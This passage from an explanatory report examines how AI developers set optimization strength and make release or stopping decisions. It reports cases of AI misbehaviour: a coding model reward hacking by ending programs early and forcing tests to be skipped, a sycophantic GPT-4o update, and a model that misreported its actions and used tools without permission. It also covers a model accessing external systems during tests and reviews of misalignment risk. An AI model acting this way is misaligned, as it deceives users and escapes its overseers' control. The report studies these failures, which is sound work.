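| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% (strength 16) |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% (strength 8) |
| Wrong positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% (strength 2) |

In each row, an intermediate strength did better on both measures than always taking the top score, so safety and usefulness did not conflict there. However, no single strength was best on both measures under every kind of error, so a developer who doesn't know which error the simulator has can't tell from these results which temperature is right. With 600 runs per setting, differences in completion of this size could also be due to chance.

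Safety and usefulness did conflict when the researchers reweighted the two scores to get the best average result. When the positions were wrong, the fitted weight on safety was zero. Out of 600 runs, the robot completed 13 more tasks safely but committed violations in 4 more runs. That trade is worthwhile if one violation does less harm than about three safely completed tasks do good, which might be true of bumping a cup but not of crushing a hand.

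A safety filter did not solve the problem. When Khattar and colleagues discarded every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, the number of unsafe choices the simulator had missed rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. The robot could also stay still if no candidate looked safe, but with more candidates, at least one almost always did. No candidate looked safe at 268 decisions with n = 5, at 3 with n = 30 and at none with n = 50 or more. The researchers did not test whether stopping would have been safe, but a developer who relies on a system to decline difficult cases should expect it to decline fewer of them as n grows.

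### Five uses compared

The table lists a suggested rule for each of five common uses. These suggestions are based on the features above, not on an experiment comparing the rules.

| Use | Who can catch a mistake | Likely damage | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | The writer, before sending | Small, usually reversible | Bayesian average |
| Code with tests | Tests, then a reviewer | Reversible until release | Satisficing |
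| Medical advice | Often nobody | Serious, sometimes permanent | Robust satisficing, measured against existing care |
| Robot control | Physical safeguards | Immediate injury | Worst-case limit on injuries, then the best average |
| Long-running agents | A person at checkpoints | Can build up unnoticed | Worst case over whole runs |

A person drafting a letter can throw away a bad version, so a developer can tune n or β for the best average rating. Gao and colleagues' curves were fairly flat near the peak, so rough tuning is acceptable. The main reason for more caution is the risk of a fault that no individual writer would notice, such as a slight political slant across millions of drafts.

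When code has tests, the natural target is to pass them all. A program that passes only after many failed attempts is no more trustworthy than one that passes on the first, and may be less so. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard, and that 20% of attempts are correct on the easy ones and 0.1% on the hard ones. On both kinds, another 2% of attempts are wrong but pass the tests. If the first attempt passes, it is correct 83% of the time. If the first 20 attempts fail and the next one passes, it is correct only 13% of the time, because the problem is almost certainly hard. The developer should therefore take the first program that passes, and hand the problem to a person after a limited number of failures. That limit matters more for code that will run a payment system than for code that will rename some files.

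The right setting for medical advice depends on what the system replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that software for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, has to perform better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly checks. They say a lower performance may be enough if it only adds to visits to a general practitioner. In the running example at s = 16, the best guarantee is 0.6. If a general practitioner's judgment alone were worth 0.5 and a dermatologist's 0.7, the developer could release the system as an addition but not as a replacement, with q = 0.4 in both cases.

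Choosing a robot's setting by an average that trades injuries against finished tasks could allow too many injuries. The developer can first exclude every setting whose injury rate might exceed a fixed limit under some plausible simulator error, then choose the remaining setting with the best average performance.

A long-running agent has to stay close to imitation at each step unless the developer can select among whole runs or add checkpoints. Another option, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is to limit how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning. The paper cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents trained this way, with approval for each step, avoided exploits that take several steps to set up. This would lower the stakes without making every action more conservative, but the developer would then depend on the person or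 model that gives the approval.

### Integrity levels in engineering

Engineers have long required systems to be more reliable when failure would have worse consequences. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that stops a machine when somebody opens its guard. It defines four safety integrity levels. A system at level 1 may fail at most once in every 10 times it is needed, and each further level is ten times stricter, so the limit at level 4 is once in 10,000. For systems that work continuously, Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives limits from one failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4.

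An engineer can choose a level using a risk graph, such as the one reproduced in SP Technical Research Institute of Sweden's *Functional Safety* (2010). The engineer rates how severe the consequences are, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the hazard and how likely the event is. The ratings lead to a level or to no requirement. Above level 4, the graph has a category for hazards where a single electronic system is not enough, however reliable it is.

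This scheme could give a minimum value for q, because the quantilizer's 1/q limit means q must be at least the reference policy's failure rate divided by the tolerated rate. If the reference policy fails once in 100,000 decisions, level 3 allows q as low as 0.01 and level 4 allows q as low as 0.1. But showing with 95% confidence that the reference policy fails that rarely would take about 300,000 decisions without a failure. A robotics company might be able to run that many in a simulator, but nobody could collect that many expert ratings.

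Engineers apply the levels to protective devices, and developers could do the same. A separate device that prevents 99 injuries in 100 lowers the stakes a hundredfold, which moves q from 1 back to 0.1 in the running example. The device has to work independently of the proxy, because optimization could otherwise lead to failures that both the device and the proxy miss.

The standard supplies a common scale and a procedure, but someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable for a particular product. Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* says the standard does not specify what integrity any given application needs. The IEC (2010) summary of the part on choosing levels says the method depends on the industry and the circumstances.

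### What the EU's risk tiers fix

The European Union's AI Act also sorts systems by consequences. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four tiers. The law bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and puts most of its obligations on high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in robotic surgery. The other two tiers are limited risk and minimal or no risk.

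The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the boundary of the high-risk tier depend more explicitly on the consequences of failure. AI counts as a safety component of a product if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for matters such as convenience or performance optimization and has no bearing on safety. Software that keeps a robot arm away from people would count, while software that only reduces the arm's energy use probably would not.

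The law sets no numbers for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says they must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The *Article 9* page adds that providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The amendment did not change either article.

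Technical standards are unlikely to fill the gap. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect them to cover procedure and leave providers and, eventually, enforcement agencies to decide which errors are acceptable. Most of the standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The obligations for high-risk systems start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

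The law also requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", a term that could mean several things. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects it to precaution, to proportionality and to the engineering principle of making risk as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a developer may consider the downsides of further caution, which a Bayesian approach also allows but a pure worst-case rule does not.

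Developers must define thresholds before testing, so a company cannot relax the failure rate it committed to after seeing which setting gives the best product. But the company chooses that rate, so two makers of the same melanoma detector could declare different levels of accuracy and both comply, if each justified its level for the use it intended.

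## What AI developers set in practice, and how three releases were decided

Neither the engineering standards nor the AI Act specifies a value for β, n or a stopping point. Some developers publish the values they used, mostly in papers on open models or older systems, and often explain how they found them.

### Settings tuned against human ratings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, with a KL coefficient of 0.02. People rated models trained with a range of coefficients and gave the best ratings to those trained at about 0.01 to 0.02. Models trained with no penalty or with a coefficient of 2 did poorly. At 0.02, one extra point of proxy score offsets the penalty for moving 50 nats away from the reference policy.

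Despite the penalty, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some reading-comprehension tests, and raising the penalty's coefficient to a hundred times its usual value did not fully restore the lost performance. The proxy had left out a skill that the developers wanted to keep, and training on that skill directly, by mixing in ordinary text prediction, protected it better than the penalty's general limit on change.

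Other developers of the period used smaller coefficients. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022) used 0.001. Its models usually stayed within 100 nats of the starting point, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and Bai and colleagues wrote that the penalty might be unnecessary. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) used 0.01 for Meta's two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. These coefficients are not strictly comparable because each team's reward model had its own scale.

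The Llama 2 team ran between 200 and 400 rounds of training and decided when to stop by testing on held-out prompts. They compared versions using their latest reward model, then had people evaluate the major ones. Because a model can learn to score well on one reward model without improving, they also tracked scores from a second reward model trained on different data, and saw no sign that the two were diverging. This check takes little extra work, but it can't detect errors that both reward models share.

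Published candidate counts are modest. The largest model of WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, drew 64 answers and returned the best. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 recipe typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt and used the best as training data. By the best-of-n formula, 64 draws correspond to 3.2 nats, and 10 to 30 draws to 1.4–2.4 nats. The WebGPT team chose n for each model size by weighing quality against the compute required, which is Simon's reason for stopping a search, rather than in response to errors in the proxy.

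### Reasoning models with little or no KL penalty

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known solution or code with tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in this way. The company used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and sampled 16 answers to each question. Every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400, it replaced the reference model with the current version of the model being trained. A penalty with a moving reference limits how fast a model changes but not how far it ends up from the original. If an output's probability doubled in each of the 26 stages, the output would end up 67 million times as probable as at the start, and a guarantee relative to the original model would be worthless.

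Several other recipes from 2025 dropped the penalty. They include *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University; *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a critical study of DeepSeek's method; *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, an open recipe for training from a base model; and *Magistral*, from the French company Mistral AI.

| Recipe | Reason for using no KL penalty |
|---|---|
| *DAPO* | A model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning |
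| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | A rule-based checker stays reliable as the model changes, and dropping the reference model saves memory |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Training was stable without a penalty and gave better results, with one less number to tune |
| *Magistral* | The model moved far away regardless, so the penalty did not justify its computing cost |

Only the argument about rule-based checkers concerns the proxy's error. The others concern performance, convenience and cost, and the developers judged performance mainly by accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. These benchmarks measure true value well if the developer wants only correct answers, but they don't measure everything a user might care about. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning and was hard to read. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, even though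 this slightly lowered accuracy.

Some developers kept the penalty. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), a recipe for unusually long training runs, notes that the recipes without a penalty often started from base models. Its team started from a model that could already reason well and found that a penalty made training more stable. They reset the reference model when performance on validation problems stalled or declined. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. There is therefore little support for copying a single β from a mathematics recipe into a product that also gives personal advice.

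### What a checkable reward changes

Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model, which is less reliable on outputs unlike its training examples. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution can grade it correctly however unusual the reasoning behind it, so a large distance from the reference policy is no longer a sign that the reward may be wrong.

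However, wrong programs can pass tests. In the coding example from the previous section, 20% of the reference policy's attempts were correct on easy problems and 0.1% on hard ones. On both, another 2% were wrong but passed the tests. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The best policy under a KL penalty then multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so the share of passing programs that are wrong is the same at every β. That share is 9% on easy problems and 95% on hard ones.

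With a small β, nearly all the model's programs pass the tests. On hard problems, the model used to fail visibly about 98% of the time. It now passes almost every time, usually with a wrong program. A large β would prevent this only by also keeping the model from improving on easy problems. Better tests would help with both kinds of problem.

Without any penalty, the objective scores a wrong program that passes the tests as highly as a correct one. Training can therefore lead the model to write either, including an exploit that the original model almost never produced. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) reports such exploits in a reasoning model trained on coding tasks. The model learned to end a program before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that made the testing software skip tests.

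*Tülu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, provides some evidence that distance from the starting model can still matter when rewards are checkable. A checker for one skill does not measure whether the model gets worse at another. The developers tried four KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, and runs that moved farther from the starting model tended to have lower average scores across their evaluations.

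DeepSeek used learned rewards more cautiously than checkable ones. The final reinforcement-learning stage for R1 lasted 1,700 steps, but Guo and colleagues used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400. They had found that longer training on these rewards led to reward hacking, with the reward rising while performance on programming problems fell. They could set this limit on overoptimization because the programming problems independently measured one ability that training on the preference reward was damaging.

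### Stopping a run for safety

A benchmark cannot show whether it is safe to continue training a model that might attack computer systems, a problem OpenAI faced in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

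The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI.

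Under this proposal, training stops until someone provides a reason to continue, instead of continuing, as is usual, until held-out scores provide a reason to stop. This matters most when the measurements are poor, because weak evidence no longer counts in favor of continuing. The developer still has to choose how much risk the documentation may leave.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

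OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

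The relative weight of reward signals is a setting like β, and a small change in it can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer and a candid one are equally common under the reference policy, but the flattering one scores 1 point lower on the primary signal and 1.5 points higher on user feedback. The combined reward is the same for both answers when feedback has 40% of the weight. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, raising that weight from 36% to 44% increases the share of flattering answers from 27% to 73%. A developer who tested several small weight changes separately could find each one harmless and still cross the 40% point by combining them.

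Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares the results with those of the old model, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI also had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

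The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because the signals from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Restoring the old model could not undo anything users had done on the new one's advice. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

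Of the three families of rules, the decision most resembles maximizing an average, since favorable results from many users outweighed a few testers' doubts. But the average measured what users reported liking, not true value. A Bayesian would have assigned some probability to the testers having noticed a real fault. If a sound update was worth 1 and a sycophantic one −9, a probability above 10% would have been enough to hold the update back. The average left out the harm that the testers may have sensed, so the decision doesn't show that averaging was the mistake.

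An evaluation that measured sycophancy directly would have provided the missing evidence. It might not have changed the decision on its own, because OpenAI then used many of its tests of model misbehavior to track progress rather than to block launches. Poor A/B test results would have counted most clearly against release under the reasons OpenAI gave, but the A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal the problem in enough detail.

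OpenAI changed both what it measures and how it decides whether to launch. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This is closer to satisficing with several targets, because popularity can no longer make up for a failure on honesty. The new rule will sometimes delay a good update because a tester disliked its style, and OpenAI still has to judge how strong a tester's objection must be to block a launch.

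### GPT-6.1 Astra and the minimum standard

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely.

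One regression was in honesty, as the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. The other was in what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision to shelve the model and described the result in the words quoted in the headline.

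This decision resembles satisficing, because the model had to meet a minimum standard on alignment and its greater capability did not compensate for falling short. An average over all its qualities could have favored release if the capability gains were large enough. A worst-case rule would have judged the model by how bad it could be given everything the tests left uncertain, whereas Jain cited poor performance that the tests had measured.

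Better results on honesty and scope authorization would have changed the decision, since those were the reasons Jain gave for it. Even higher scores on writing or long tasks would not have addressed them. They could have made the problem more serious, because a model that works longer without help has more opportunities to exceed its permission, and fewer people are watching when it misreports what it did.

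Users also lost less than they might have when OpenAI withheld the model, because the alternative was a recent and capable one. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), though it did not give this as a reason for withholding the new model.

OpenAI could have caused the regressions by training the model too hard against a proxy, but new training data, a different mix of tasks or greater capability could also explain them. The case is evidence about choosing between finished models, which a developer can do without knowing why one of them is worse.

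In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a series of checks, including isolated environments during research, alignment tests and monitoring in internal use, and further protections at public release. The company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

A minimum standard becomes less reliable if a company keeps producing candidates until one passes. Prinster and colleagues designed their search to avoid this problem. If developers also use the test results to guide training, the tests become another proxy. Developers can reduce both problems by keeping some tests out of training and replacing them after each failure.

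### METR's review of Anthropic's risk finding

Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into separate claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment.

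These claims resemble a Bayesian average because they concern probabilities and expected harm, and they allow for some bad cases. Under a pure worst-case rule, "very unlikely" would not be enough.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

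That reason is closer to Carey's case of capped harm than to an average. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, nobody needs to know its aims to rule one out. The cap lasts only until models become more capable. Evidence of greater capability, especially capability that a model had concealed during testing, would therefore have changed METR's conclusion the most. Anthropic lists hidden capabilities among the limitations of its own analysis, along with the possibility that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

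METR already thought the risk was low, so better evidence of alignment would not have reversed the conclusion about July. It would have given a reason to expect the risk to stay low in more capable models.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk if it existed. This matters because a reassuring result is strong evidence of low risk only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high, and the assessment finds a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it would also find a low risk 70% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring result reduces the probability of high risk only to 7.6%. If it would make that mistake 10% of the time, the probability falls to 1.2%.

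The review was fairly light. METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review appeared in October, about three months after the date the assessment covered, so it could inform Anthropic's later decisions but not the decision about whether to use the July models.

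A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR had much more access this time, including to extensive data that Anthropic had not published. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A developer who decides by expected harm could continue on this evidence, but one who had promised to act at the threshold would have to either decide whether a plausible crossing counts or wait for proof while the models improve.
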